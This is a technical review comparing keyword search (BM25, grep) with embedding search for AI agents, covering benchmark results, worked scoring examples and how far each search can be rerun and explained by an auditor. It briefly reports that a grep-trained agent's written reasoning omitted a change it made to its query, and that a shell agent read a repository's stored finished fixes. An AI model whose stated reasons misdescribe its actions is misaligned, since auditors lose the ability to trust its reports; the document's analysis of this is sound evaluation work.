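GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the same tools, but their scores differed by 13 points. Hsu and colleagues read trajectories from questions that only GPT-5.5 got right and noticed a pattern in Opus that they call premature branch commitment. The agent finds a weak candidate early and keeps searching for more about it instead of returning to the clues in the question.

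One question was which school an artist had mentioned in a November 2019 interview. The clues were that the artist had grown up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name took its present spelling around 1316, and had called social media "dangerous". Opus's first search returned a page mentioning a musician called Renato Paris. Opus then searched for his biography, a collaborator, the Italian town of Forlì and several music colleges, though nothing had linked him to the clues.

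GPT-5.5 also chose wrong candidates. It tried Warrington as the town without success, then went back to the clues about population and spelling. That led it to Crawley and, after another wrong candidate, to the singer Dani Sylvia.

The team illustrates this habit with examples but doesn't count how often it caused a wrong answer. Opus also ran half as many searches per question as GPT-5.5, so it may often have lost because it stopped early. In the Renato Paris case, the agent's queries and stated reasons make the mistake easy to follow, but they would be just as readable if the queries had gone to an embedding tool.

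*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, September 2026) adds a step to Pi-Serini meant to prevent such poor starts. Before the agent does anything else, the system splits the question into about ten clues and runs a BM25 search for each. A reranker, a neural model that scores each document against the full question, then picks five of the roughly 2,500 documents found. With this step, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.5%.

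The new agent had 15 minutes per question instead of five, but the extra time probably explains little of the gain. When Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an hour, its score on 100 questions rose by only one point. The reranker matters more to the comparison with embeddings, because the improved system is no longer a pure keyword search. An auditor has to explain a neural model's score to show why a document ranked in the top five, as with embedding search.

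Hamidi Rad and colleagues also traced GPT-5.5's 79 remaining errors. The searches failed to return any document containing the answer in only three cases. In 44, the searches returned one but the agent never previewed it, and in nine, the agent previewed one but didn't open or cite it. In the other 23, the agent opened or cited a document containing the answer and still got the question wrong.

### Boolean queries

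A strong model can also write more precise keyword queries. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, built LogicalRAG, which lets an agent combine words with AND, OR and NOT, and require exact phrases. The shop's agent could search for *(refund OR reimbursement OR "money back") AND unopened*. LogicalRAG finds the passages that meet these conditions and ranks them with BM25.

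The team compared LogicalRAG with an agent that followed the same search procedure but used hybrid search. Both used the Qwen3.5-Plus model and answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. On collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, the hybrid agent averaged 80.7% and LogicalRAG 78.4%. Most of the gap came from one benchmark, MuSiQue, where the hybrid agent led by almost 7 points. On a much larger Wikipedia collection, LogicalRAG scored 71.7% and the hybrid agent 71.6%.

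Adding embeddings gained nothing on the large collection and increased index preparation time from 1.3 hours to 52. LogicalRAG got this result with ordinary BM25 settings (*k*₁ of 1.2 and *b* of 0.75), so the extreme values that helped Pi-Serini may matter mainly for long documents. Removing the logical operators lowered accuracy only slightly, from 73.6% to 71.2% on a smaller set of questions.

Zeng and colleagues think agents can steer keyword search more easily than embedding search. Replacing "refund" with "reimbursement" barely changes an embedding query because the words mean nearly the same thing, so the tool tends to return the same passages, while a keyword search can return completely different ones. When agents repeated a search for the same fact, LogicalRAG's results overlapped less, and its agent recovered from failed first searches more often.

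The team also argues that logical search becomes competitive as models improve, but their results only partly support this. LogicalRAG trailed by 3 points with the smallest model, 0.4 with the next, 2.3 with a larger one and 0 with Qwen3.5-Plus.

In another test, the team removed the passages needed for the answer and checked whether agents would decline to reply. LogicalRAG declined in 82.8% of cases and gave unsupported wrong answers in 8.3%, compared with 76.7% and 12.8% for the hybrid agent. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents can recognize missing evidence more easily when an explicit query fails repeatedly, whereas embedding search keeps returning related passages. They didn't test this explanation separately, and a keyword search can also fail because the agent chose the wrong words.

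### Half a million company documents

The shop's files resemble office documents more than Wikipedia. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 500 questions about a fictional company's wiki pages, chats, tickets and emails. In July 2026, they tested the same questions on collections that grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The smallest collection already contained all the relevant documents, along with misleading ones that covered the same subject but gave the wrong version, date or decision.

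BM25 and embedding search each ran once per question and passed five chunks to the Qwen3.6-27B model. On a 100-point scale for correct and complete answers, BM25 scored 74.7 and embedding search 58.1 with the smallest collection. With the largest, they scored 50.5 and 29.9. Wang and colleagues explain that the questions contain precise words to match, while the misleading documents are close in meaning, so embedding search is more likely to retrieve them by mistake. The outdated marketing page in the shop's files is an example. The embedding model was also fairly small, at 0.6 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

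An agent that searched the raw files with grep started slightly ahead of BM25, at 77.4, but fell to 30.7 with the full collection. Its grep tool returned at most 30 file names, not ranked by relevance, which would hurt more as the number of matches grew. On a sample of 150 questions with the full collection, replacing the file tools with BM25 raised the agent's score from 36.9 to 69.4 and cut its model calls from 36 per question to six. A single BM25 search without an agent scored 54.8.

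This is good evidence for giving an agent ranked results when it searches a large collection. It doesn't show whether the ranking has to be lexical, because the team didn't test an agent with embedding search.

### Why embeddings looked better on code

Benchmarks of code search have often shown embedding models well ahead of BM25, even though coding agents do well with grep. Xue and colleagues built the Repo-Premium benchmark to find out why. Each query describes a software change in the words of a bug report or pull request (a change submitted by a programmer). The search tool ranks the project's files, and the correct results are the files that the change edited. The main set has 1,265 queries about ten Python projects.

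The team scored rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct files near the top. If there is one correct file and it comes at rank *r* in the first ten, the score is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1).

First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

On the bug reports, embedding search led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched the same 1,000-character chunks. Embedding models need short chunks because they cut off long inputs, but BM25 works better on whole files. When BM25 searched whole files, the lead fell to 0.034, which is small enough to be due to chance. On three sets of pull requests, the lead fell from 0.128–0.191 to 0.059–0.125. The team chose the whole-file setting using the same queries used for testing, which gives BM25 a slight advantage.

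The results also depended on which files counted as correct. Programmers who fix a bug often edit test files too, and some benchmarks count these as correct answers. On the bug reports, embedding search ranked a test file first for 59% of queries, compared with 34% for BM25, so counting edited test files as correct raised the lead of embeddings from 0.034 to 0.165.

BM25 also needs cleaner queries. Many projects give contributors a form with headings and checklists, and BM25 matches the form's text too. On recent pull requests for Django, a framework for building websites, BM25 scored only 0.010 until the team removed this text, which had little effect on the embedding model.

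### When the words don't match

Even with these corrections, embedding search kept some of its lead on pull requests. For the Django query "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", embedding search ranked the correct file first, while BM25, searching short chunks, didn't put it in the top ten. The words the query shared with the file were too common in Django's code to single it out. On another query, which named the function simplify_regexp, BM25 ranked the correct file first and embedding search scored only 0.33.

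This is a milder vocabulary mismatch than the shop's, because the query and the file share some words, though no distinctive ones. Xue and colleagues sorted 604 queries by the rarest word they shared with the correct file. In the quarter where that word was most common, embedding search led whole-file BM25 by 0.125. In the quarter where it was rarest, BM25 led by 0.046. The difference is clear only across groups of queries, and the rarity of the shared word poorly predicts the result for any single query.

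Small changes in wording can reverse the result. The title of one pull request to the pandas data library used "DOC" and "docs", so BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the correct file eighth, while embedding search ranked it first. When a language model rewrote the description in terms of what the function did wrong, BM25 ranked the file first and embedding search seventh.

An agent can often supply the missing words. Xue and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, to list function names, file names and error terms that the code relevant to each query might contain, without showing it the correct files. Adding these terms to the queries raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19, which put it ahead of embedding search on all four query sets, though only the lead on bug reports was statistically clear. The same terms helped embedding search much less. Adding ordinary search phrases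 without identifiers did almost nothing.

The language model may have remembered these projects, including their naming habits, from its training. The method still worked on changes made after the model's release, so the model wasn't just recalling the fixes. But it might do worse on a company's private code or on a policy full of internal names. The shop's agent can guess "reimbursement" because it is an ordinary synonym. If the policy used a name the shop had invented for its returns scheme, the agent would have to see that name before it could search for it.

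People who describe a symptom also tend to leave out the words a programmer would use. In a set of bug reports for TypeScript and Rust projects, a simple grep ranking put no correct file in the top ten for 76% of queries, compared with 40% for pull requests in four languages. Some of this difference may come from the projects rather than the style of writing.

Rewording the questions also hurt BM25 on the company documents. For the smallest collection, BM25 scored 63.9 on about 150 questions that Wang and colleagues had paraphrased, compared with 81.3 on a sample with the original wording. It still beat embedding search, which scored 51.8 on the paraphrased questions.

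Embedding search does best on subjects its model was trained on. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), an embedding model trained on Greek specialist text scored 0.667 on that kind of text, against 0.585 for BM25, though BM25 did better outside those subjects. Embeddings also help with everyday questions when the system can search only once. In *CeQe* (2026), adding them to BM25 raised recall in the first 100 results from 0.66 to 0.80 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and from 0.75 to 0.92 on another question set. An agent that can reword its query and search again may need embeddings less.

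### Running both

Using embeddings only for the queries that need them would save computation, but Xue and colleagues couldn't predict which queries those were. BM25 beat embedding search on about a quarter of the bug reports and a fifth of the recent pull requests. The team built about 30 routers, programs that choose a tool for each query. The best one did no better on new queries than always merging the two rankings.

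| Method | Development queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on whole files | 0.507 | 0.432 |
| Embedding search | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Both, merged | 0.609 | 0.551 |
| BM25 with generated identifiers | 0.625 | 0.534 |
| That search merged with embedding search | 0.638 | 0.578 |

The scores on new queries count edited test files as correct, which favours embeddings, but the merged rankings also won when Xue and colleagues excluded those files. They recommend keeping embedding search and merging it with whole-file BM25. For a project that people rarely search, they suggest generating identifiers instead, because this avoids building an embedding index. They estimate that the index becomes cheaper after about 158 queries.

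The benefit is less clear for agents. In the team's test of 96 coding tasks, the choice of search tool made little difference overall. But embedding search helped the agent find at least one correct file when the task description had few rare words, and BM25 did better when the description had many.

In an earlier version of that test, the agent edited exactly the right files in 33% of 30 tasks with the shell and 17% with the BM25 tool. However, the project's stored history still contained the finished fixes, and in eight of the 30 shell runs the agent had read a later version that covered all the correct files. After the team removed the history and cut off network access, the shell's score fell to 13%, while the BM25 tool's stayed at 17%.

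In April 2026, an engineer writing for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes server software, tested an index that combined BM25 and embeddings on nine real Kubernetes bugs. Three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, had five minutes to fix each bug. One could see only snippets from the index, another had a full copy of the code with grep and file reading, and the third had both. The index-only agent averaged 76 seconds per bug, and the other two averaged about 145. The agent with both used the most tokens, 264,000 per bug compared with fewer than 190,000 for each of the others, mainly because it made more calls to the model.

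The index also combined BM25 with embeddings, so this test can't separate their effects, and nine bugs are too few to rank the set-ups. The account of what went wrong is more useful. All three agents did well when a bug report named the exact file and function. On harder bugs, they often found the right code but didn't look for other places that needed the same change. In one case, the index-only agent fixed one function that sorted containers in the wrong order but missed a second with the same fault.

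## Can a lexical search be rerun and explained?

When Vercel describes grep results as "deterministic, explainable", it is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. An auditor can read the query, because it consists of ordinary words or a pattern.
2. The auditor knows the rule that decides whether a piece of text matches.
3. The same search on the same files gives the same result.
4. The auditor can therefore say why the search returned each line and why it left the others out.

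All of this holds for a simple grep search of a folder that nobody has changed. It becomes less certain when a tool ranks its results, the agent chains commands, or the harness shortens the output. The argument also covers only the search, not the agent's choice of search terms.

### A BM25 score, worked out by hand

BM25 tests the argument harder than grep does, because it ranks documents as well as matching them. With the constant *k*₁ + 1 that many search tools include, each query word adds

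IDF × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

to a document's score. As before, *f* is the word's count in the document and *L* is the document's length relative to the average. The weight for rare words is

IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)),

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 documents, with "refund" in 50 of them and "deadline" in 10. The search tool uses the common settings *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, and the agent searches for "refund deadline". One document of average length contains "refund" three times and "deadline" once.

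| Word | Documents containing it | IDF | Times in this document | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 50 | 2.99 | 3 | 4.69 |
| deadline | 10 | 4.56 | 1 | 4.56 |

The document's total score is 9.25. The auditor can see that one use of "deadline" counts for almost as much as three uses of "refund" because fewer documents contain "deadline". The auditor can also calculate how a change would affect the score. If the document were twice as long but had the same search-term counts, it would score 7.10.

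Another document has the text "money can be returned within 30 days". It answers the customer's question but scores 0 because it contains neither query word. Adding "returned" to the query would give it a positive score.

Explaining why a document came eleventh when the agent saw only ten takes more work, because the auditor needs the scores of the ten documents above it, and every score depends on the rest of the collection. Suppose one document mentions only "deadline", three times, and another mentions only "refund", three times. Both are of average length, and the first ranks higher, with a score of 7.16 to the second's 4.69. The shop then adds 200 tickets of average length that mention "deadline" but not "refund", and leaves the two documents unchanged. "Deadline" is no longer rare, so the first document's score drops to 2.74. The second's rises to 4.98, which puts it above the first.

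### Knowing which BM25 it is

The auditor needs the right formula to do these sums. "BM25" covers many variants, according to *Supporting Interoperability Between Open-Source Search Engines with the Common Index File Format* (2020), and search engines that use the name can rank documents differently because they process text, calculate scores and break ties in different ways. For example, leaving out the constant factor *k*₁ + 1 would turn the 9.25 above into 4.20.

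Lucene, the open-source search library underneath Anserini, also saves time by rounding document lengths to fit in a single byte, according to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025). The rounding usually has a negligible effect on search quality, but even a careful hand calculation may differ slightly from the software's score.

Text processing matters more for an explanation because it determines which words count as the same. Many search tools use stemming, which strips word endings so that "refunds" and "refunded" both count as "refund". With stemming, a search for "return" would find the sentence about money being returned, which would otherwise score 0.

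Settings can also matter a great deal. *BM25S* (2024) compared several on 15 test collections. Changing *k*₁ from 1.5 to 0.9 and *b* from 0.75 to 0.4 raised the average quality score only slightly, from 39.7 to 41.1, but the score rose from 48.1 to 63.8 on one collection and fell from 49.3 to 40.8 on another. An auditor can look up the settings if the operator kept a record of them.

### Getting the same result twice

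Rebuilding a BM25 index can change the search results even when the documents and settings are identical. Lin and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, built five Lucene indexes from each of several collections and ran the same queries on all five. Lucene breaks ties between documents with equal scores using internal numbers it assigns during indexing. These numbers differ between builds because Lucene adds documents in parallel.

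Overall search quality usually changed only in the fourth decimal place. An auditor might still notice the difference if two of the shop's near-identical reply templates tied for tenth place, because the agent would see one after the first build and the other after the second. Breaking ties by a permanent document name prevents this, but it made simple queries about 18% to 26% slower.

Grep has an advantage here because whether a line contains a string doesn't depend on any other line. But the same command can behave differently under different configuration files or language settings. *GrepSeek*, the May 2026 paper on training an agent to search with shell commands, describes a search engine that avoids this by ignoring users' personal configuration files and always using the same language settings.

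The paper also describes a way to speed up grep without changing its output. An index of words identifies every document that could match, and the software then runs the original command only on those documents. On 21 million Wikipedia passages, this cut the average search time from 5.39 seconds to 0.07.

The files are harder to control, because an auditor needs them as they were at the time of the search. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million searches that other people's agents had sent to a public research service. The logs contained the queries but not the results, so the team reconstructed the results by sending the queries again, which worked because the service searches fixed snapshots of the web. The service uses embedding search, so keeping old data helps with embedding search as well as lexical tools.

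### An agent trained to use grep

*GrepSeek* is a good test of the argument because it claims that its agent's searches are easy to interpret and also reports cases where the agent failed. Its developers trained the agent from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, in two stages.

The first stage required 10,000 examples of successful searches. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, played two roles in producing them. As the Tutor, it received a question and its correct answer, then worked backwards to find a command that would return a passage supporting the answer, without using the answer as a search term. If the question needed several steps, it took a fact from that passage, looked for a command that would find that fact, and repeated the process until it reached the question. The software then put the commands in forward order. As the Planner, the model drafted the reasoning for each step without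 access to the answer, and as the Tutor it then edited this reasoning to fit the command.

In the second stage, the agent tried each question five times, and training favoured the attempts whose answers shared the most words with the correct one. Answers in the wrong format received no reward.

The finished grep agent averaged 0.523 on eight question-answering benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best embedding agent, which used the same base model and also learned by trial and error, averaged 0.495. The gap was wider on BrowseComp-Plus, where the grep agent answered 34% of questions correctly and the embedding agent 19%. The grep agent's average fell to 0.324 without the training examples and to 0.380 without the second training stage.

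The agent did significantly worse than the best embedding agent on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. The developers acknowledge that the agent struggles when a name or phrase appears in a different form in the text, and that grep cannot put the most relevant passage first.

The agent's developers describe its search behaviour as "directly interpretable", and their evidence is that they could count what it did. Nearly all its searches looked for a fixed string, and 70% of its commands applied one filter after another. During the second stage of training, the number of commands per question fell from 3.06 to 2.56, while the number of lines it requested at a time rose from about five to about ten. Such counts help show how a search strategy changes, but the developers didn't test whether anyone could use the commands to find the cause of a wrong answer.

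### Two wrong answers

One question asked who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. The agent's first command was

`rg -F "Citibank" corpus.jsonl | rg -i -F "founded" | head -n 8`

Ripgrep, or `rg`, is a fast version of grep, and each vertical bar passes the output of one command to the next. The command finds passages that contain "Citibank", keeps those that also contain "founded", and shows the first eight in file order. The agent eventually answered Abraham Lincoln, but the correct answer is James Madison, who was president when Citibank was founded in 1812.

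The embedding agent found a passage that gives this date and contains both "Citibank" and "founded". The passage therefore passed both filters, and the developers conclude that other matches came before it in the file. An auditor could check this by rerunning the command without the eight-line limit. The argument for lexical search is strongest in cases like this, where the auditor can identify the exact part of the command that kept the passage out of the results.

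In the other case, the agent had to find the birthplace of the French politician Édouard Vaillant. It searched for his name together with "born" and got no results. It later searched for "Edouard Vaillant", without the accent, and found a passage about a historian who had written a book on Vaillant. It then answered Paris, but the correct answer is Vierzon.

The accent that the developers blame can't be the whole explanation. The embedding agent found Vaillant's biography, and the text it received has the accented name in the first line and "born" soon after, so the first grep search should apparently have matched it. One possible cause is how the file stores É, which can be a single character, an E followed by a separate accent, or an escape code. These can look the same on screen, but the search engine compares bytes. The biography's title has no accent, so the later search should have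 matched it too, unless the eight-line limit cut it off.

An auditor with the original file could settle both points in a few minutes, but someone who read only the commands would probably accept the accent as the explanation.

### Commands that are hard to read

Lexical search commands are short, but some are hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full shell, about 17% of its shell commands used regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns of characters. Even someone who knows the notation can misjudge what a pattern will miss. For example, `refund.{0,40}days` matches "refund" followed by "days" no more than 40 characters later. It finds "refund within 45 days" but misses "you have 45 days to request a refund", where "days" comes first.

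Filters that remove lines can be worse. Suppose the shop's agent looks for a rule about ordinary goods with

`grep "unopened" policies.txt | grep -v "sale"`

The second part of the command discards every line that contains "sale". If the policy reads "Except for sale items, we reimburse unopened goods within 45 days", the command finds the right sentence and then discards it. The output doesn't show which part removed the line, so the auditor has to run each part separately. A pipeline with five or six parts may take a while to understand, even if it is deterministic.

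### What the agent actually saw

Rerunning a command may return more text than the model received. The eight-line limits in the Citibank and Vaillant searches are visible in the commands, but the harness also capped each result at 2,048 tokens, or 6,000 on BrowseComp-Plus, and the commands don't show that cap. An auditor who reran a command without it might find a passage that the cap had cut off and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

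Harnesses can also remove text that the model has already seen. The best-scoring history setting that Li and colleagues tried with GPT-5.4 nano cut each result to 20,000 characters. It also replaced all but the latest 12 turns with short placeholders once the accumulated results passed 240,000 characters. Another setting could also replace the older history with a model-written summary.

Deleting old results may help the agent focus. Accuracy was 77% when the harness replaced them with placeholders, compared with 72% when it kept everything. But a passage that appears in the log at step 10 may no longer be in the model's context when it writes its answer at step 40. To explain such an answer, the auditor needs a record of what each command returned and a record of the text in the model's context at each step.

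### Why did the agent choose those words?

After its first Citibank search failed, the agent searched for passages containing both "Citibank" and "1863". It wrote that the bank traced back to a 19th-century charter and that it was checking whether the text linked 1863 to the bank's founding, but it never explained where the year came from. The year may have been in the first search's results, which the paper prints only in part, or it may have come from the model's training data. A complete log would show whether the year was in those results, but not whether they prompted the second search.

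The guess also limited the new results to passages that mentioned 1863. One of them reported that a forerunner of Citibank received its charter that year, which the agent took as confirmation. An auditor can follow the mistake from that point on, but the guess that caused it remains unexplained.

The agent's written reasoning doesn't always describe its queries accurately. In the Vaillant case, the agent wrote that it would search for the name again without "born". The command it ran also dropped the accent from "Édouard", which the reasoning doesn't mention.

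The training method is another reason for caution about the agent's stated reasons. In the examples the agent learned from, the Tutor was instructed to write natural forward reasoning, "not as a justification written after the fact", even though it had settled on each command before it edited the reasoning. It could use only facts available at that step, and a final check rejected examples whose reasoning or search terms relied on something the agent hadn't yet learned. (That check might well have rejected the 1863 search.) These rules make the reasoning plausible, but they don't make it a record of how a model arrived at a command. The second stage of training rewarded correct answers in the right format, so it gave the agent no direct incentive to report its reasons accurately. Those reasons may often be true, but the training provides no evidence that they are.

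An auditor can get some help explaining a query by checking whether its new words appeared in earlier search results. Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the words in a query that weren't in the previous one had appeared in text returned by earlier searches. Their method scores a query with no new words as zero, which lowers the average. Leaving out near-repeats of the previous query raises it to about 70%.

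A match suggests where the agent may have picked up a word. As the team points out, it doesn't prove that the retrieved text caused the agent to use the word, since the logs don't show what the agent paid attention to. Words without a match might be synonyms of something in the results, or they might come from the model's memory or the user's original question, which the search service never received. All these queries went to an embedding tool, so an auditor can trace words this way whichever kind of search the agent uses.

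Explaining why an agent never tried a query is even harder, but logs can at least show general habits. In the sessions Ning and colleagues analysed, agents broadened their query in only 9% of steps and nearly repeated the previous one in 32%. In searches for a simple fact, near-repeats rose to 43% by the ninth step. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) similarly found that agents alternated between heavily rewriting a query and resending an old one, and that they added or removed individual words only in the early steps.

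That study suggests that such habits come more from the model's abilities and training than from the quality of the search results. If so, the shop's manager could read every command in the trajectory and still not learn why the agent never tried "reimbursement".

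## How far can an embedding match be explained?

If an embedding search had returned the outdated marketing page instead of the returns policy, the shop's auditor would have had only a similarity score to check, with no matching words. The auditor could easily have recalculated the score, but would have found it hard to interpret.

### An exact score without labels

Most embedding searches compare a query vector *q* with a document vector *d* by cosine similarity:

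cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*d*ₘ) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

Suppose a very small model used three numbers per vector and turned the query "refund" into (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the marketing page into (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing, and the score is

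0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96.

If the returns policy's vector is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), it scores 0.36 + 0.512 + 0 = 0.872 and loses to the marketing page by 0.088. The auditor can break down this gap too, since the marketing page scores 0.12 higher on the first number and 0.032 lower on the second.

These sums are as exact as a BM25 score, but each part belongs to a dimension instead of a word, and training doesn't assign the dimensions any meaning. The way a score is divided among the dimensions is also arbitrary. Applying the same rotation to every vector can change the parts, but it leaves every score the same because the angles between the vectors don't change. One such rotation turns the query into (1, 0, 0) and the marketing page into (0.96, −0.28, 0). The score is still 0.96, but all of it comes from the first dimension.

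Real vectors are much longer. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested one model with 768 numbers per vector and another with 2,560.

### What to save for a replay

An auditor can rerun an embedding search without understanding its scores, but only if the operator saved the query, any instruction the software added to it, the model version, the index, the settings, and the chunks and their vectors as they were when the search first ran.

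An embedding model's limit on how much text it accepts can fully explain a miss. Wikum and colleagues cut documents at 350 tokens for one model and 512 for the other. Text past the cutoff has no effect on the vector. If the 45-day rule came past the cutoff in a long chunk, the auditor could establish that the search never used it.

Reproducing an approximate search may require the saved index as well as the vectors. Some systems group the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the query. Others link each vector to its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. Building either index often involves random choices, so an operator who saves the vectors but rebuilds the index may get a different tenth result for the same query. An operator with a few thousand documents can avoid this by comparing the query with every vector. Even then, rounding differences between processors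 can occasionally swap two chunks with almost equal scores.

When a provider updates a hosted model, the new version gives the same query a different vector, which can't be meaningfully compared with document vectors from the old version. The operator then has to convert the whole collection to vectors again, and can't reproduce the old search unless someone kept the old vectors.

Saving each query's vector takes little storage, about four kilobytes for a vector of 1,024 numbers. With that vector and the old index, an auditor can repeat the search even after the provider has withdrawn the model. However, the auditor can't find out what "reimbursement" would have returned, because only the old model could turn that word into a comparable vector.

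### Changing a word and searching again

The simplest way to explain a match also needs a working copy of the model. The auditor removes or replaces a word in the document, converts the new text into a vector and sees how much the score changes. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field, call the version that removes words feature ablation. They describe a study of a ranking model based on BERT, an early language model, in which each document's score depended on only a few words. Many of these words also appeared in the query. (That model read the query and document together instead of comparing two vectors.)

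An auditor can test why a search left out a document by changing its wording. If a policy ranks fourteenth, the auditor can replace "reimbursement" with "refund" in a copy and search again. A rise to third place would show that the wording mattered. If the rank doesn't change, the word may still have mattered, since another phrase in the policy might carry the same meaning. The test also doesn't show how the model represents either word.

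More elaborate methods try to describe what the model responded to. Anand and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation reproduces the model's decisions, and an explanation can sound convincing even when its fidelity is low. They were surprised by how many papers claimed a search system was interpretable but supported the claim only with anecdotal tests.

### Imitating the ranking with keywords

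Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, looked for a keyword query that would make BM25 return the same documents as a neural ranking model. They called this the equivalent query. Their program finds it by trial and error:

1. It collects the words in the neural model's top ten documents.
2. Starting from an empty query, it creates up to 30 new versions at a time by adding or removing a word.
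3. It runs each version through BM25 and measures how closely the top ten matches the neural model's.
4. It continues from the best version found so far, going back to an earlier one if necessary, and finally reports the best of all.

For a question about the most popular food in Switzerland, one model's equivalent query included "vacherin", a Swiss cheese, and another's included a shortened form of "Appenzeller", also a Swiss cheese. The program chose these words because they helped BM25 find the same documents as the neural models. This doesn't prove that the words affected the neural models' scores, so an auditor can't conclude from them that the models had connected Swiss food with cheese.

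The imitation was also only partly successful. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the equivalent queries scored 0.49 to 0.52 across the five models, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the original queries. By a simpler measure of overlap, scores of 0.49 to 0.52 roughly correspond to sharing six or seven documents out of ten.

The equivalent queries retrieved good documents even when they didn't retrieve the same ones as the embedding model, so a keyword query can work well as a search and still explain the model's ranking poorly. For ANCE, a model that compares single vectors, the equivalent queries reached an nDCG of 0.60, close to ANCE's own 0.65 and well above the 0.46 of BM25 with the original queries.

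The method is little help in explaining why a document is missing from the results, because it takes its words only from documents that the neural model ranked highly. The auditor could check whether the returns policy lacked those words, but that would only suggest a reason for its absence.

### Splitting a vector into concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from them. If each feature stands for something recognisable, people can read the vector as a list of concepts.

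In *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), Park, Kim and Ko trained sparse autoencoders on vectors that the embedding model SimLM produced for about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as each vector had numbers, but in one version only about 32 features were active for each text. A language model then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a short description of the feature. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was described as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". To explain a match, an auditor compares the features active in the query with those active in the passage.

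The team tested how faithful the rebuilt vectors were by searching with them instead of the originals. Each query scored the reciprocal of the correct passage's rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second), or 0 if the passage fell outside the top ten. The original vectors averaged 0.411, compared with 0.328 for vectors rebuilt from about 32 features and 0.371 for those rebuilt from 128. The features therefore left out information that affected the rankings.

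Using more features preserved more of that information but made each feature less clear. In another test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of ten passages, nine of which activated the same feature. It was right 86% of the time with 32 features per text and 76% with 128. An earlier study, *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024), tried to keep more of the information that matters for ranking by training its autoencoder to preserve the relations between queries and documents as well as the vectors themselves.

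Xetrieval, a method from May 2026, addresses the problem that some features are too vague to explain much. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, suggest that a document's purpose or main message can influence its score without showing up as a clear feature. Their method has five steps:

1. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a description of its purpose and a set of questions and answers.
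2. The embedding model converts these texts into vectors, and three small networks learn to predict them from the document's own vector.
3. A sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary from the vectors of queries, documents and generated texts.
4. To explain a match, the software lists the features active in both the query and at least one of the document's four vectors, meaning the original and the three predictions.
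5. Descriptions written by a language model turn this list into an explanation.

In one example, the query was about Marx's account of profit, and the document discussed surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found two shared features, one of which was "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

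The team also tested whether the shared features affected the score. Removing those features' directions from the document's original vector lowered its similarity to the query on all seven datasets. Keeping only those directions raised it. Both changes were larger than with the same number of features from the ordinary autoencoder. Features found in the document but not in the query had the opposite effects.

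This is better evidence than a plausible description, because it measures the effect on the score. But the team changed the features as a group, so the test doesn't show how much each one contributed or whether its description was right. In the Marx example, the last two features were active only in the predicted vectors, while the retriever had scored the original ones. An auditor who read "Surplus value and capitalist profit" as the reason for the match would go beyond what the test showed. The method also requires access to the vectors, so it can't explain matches from a hosted search service that returns only rankings or scores.

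### Explaining an absence

Explaining why the search left out the returns policy requires comparing it with the documents that took its place. Park and colleagues came closest to testing this. They showed people a query, two passages and the features active in each text, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. When both passages were relevant but only one was in the top 1,000, people chose correctly 94% of the time. When the relevant passage was outside the top 1,000 and one not marked as relevant was inside it, they chose correctly 92% of the time. Choosing the more relevant passage would often have been wrong in the second case, so the features probably helped.

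However, the team didn't report how well people did without the feature descriptions, and the top 1,000 is a generous cut-off. The shop's auditor wants to know why the policy came fourteenth instead of tenth. The scores may be very close, so the part of the vector that the features leave out could decide the order. Cai and colleagues explained one query and document at a time. An auditor could run Xetrieval on both the policy and the marketing page and compare the lists, but the team didn't test whether this explains why one outranks the other.

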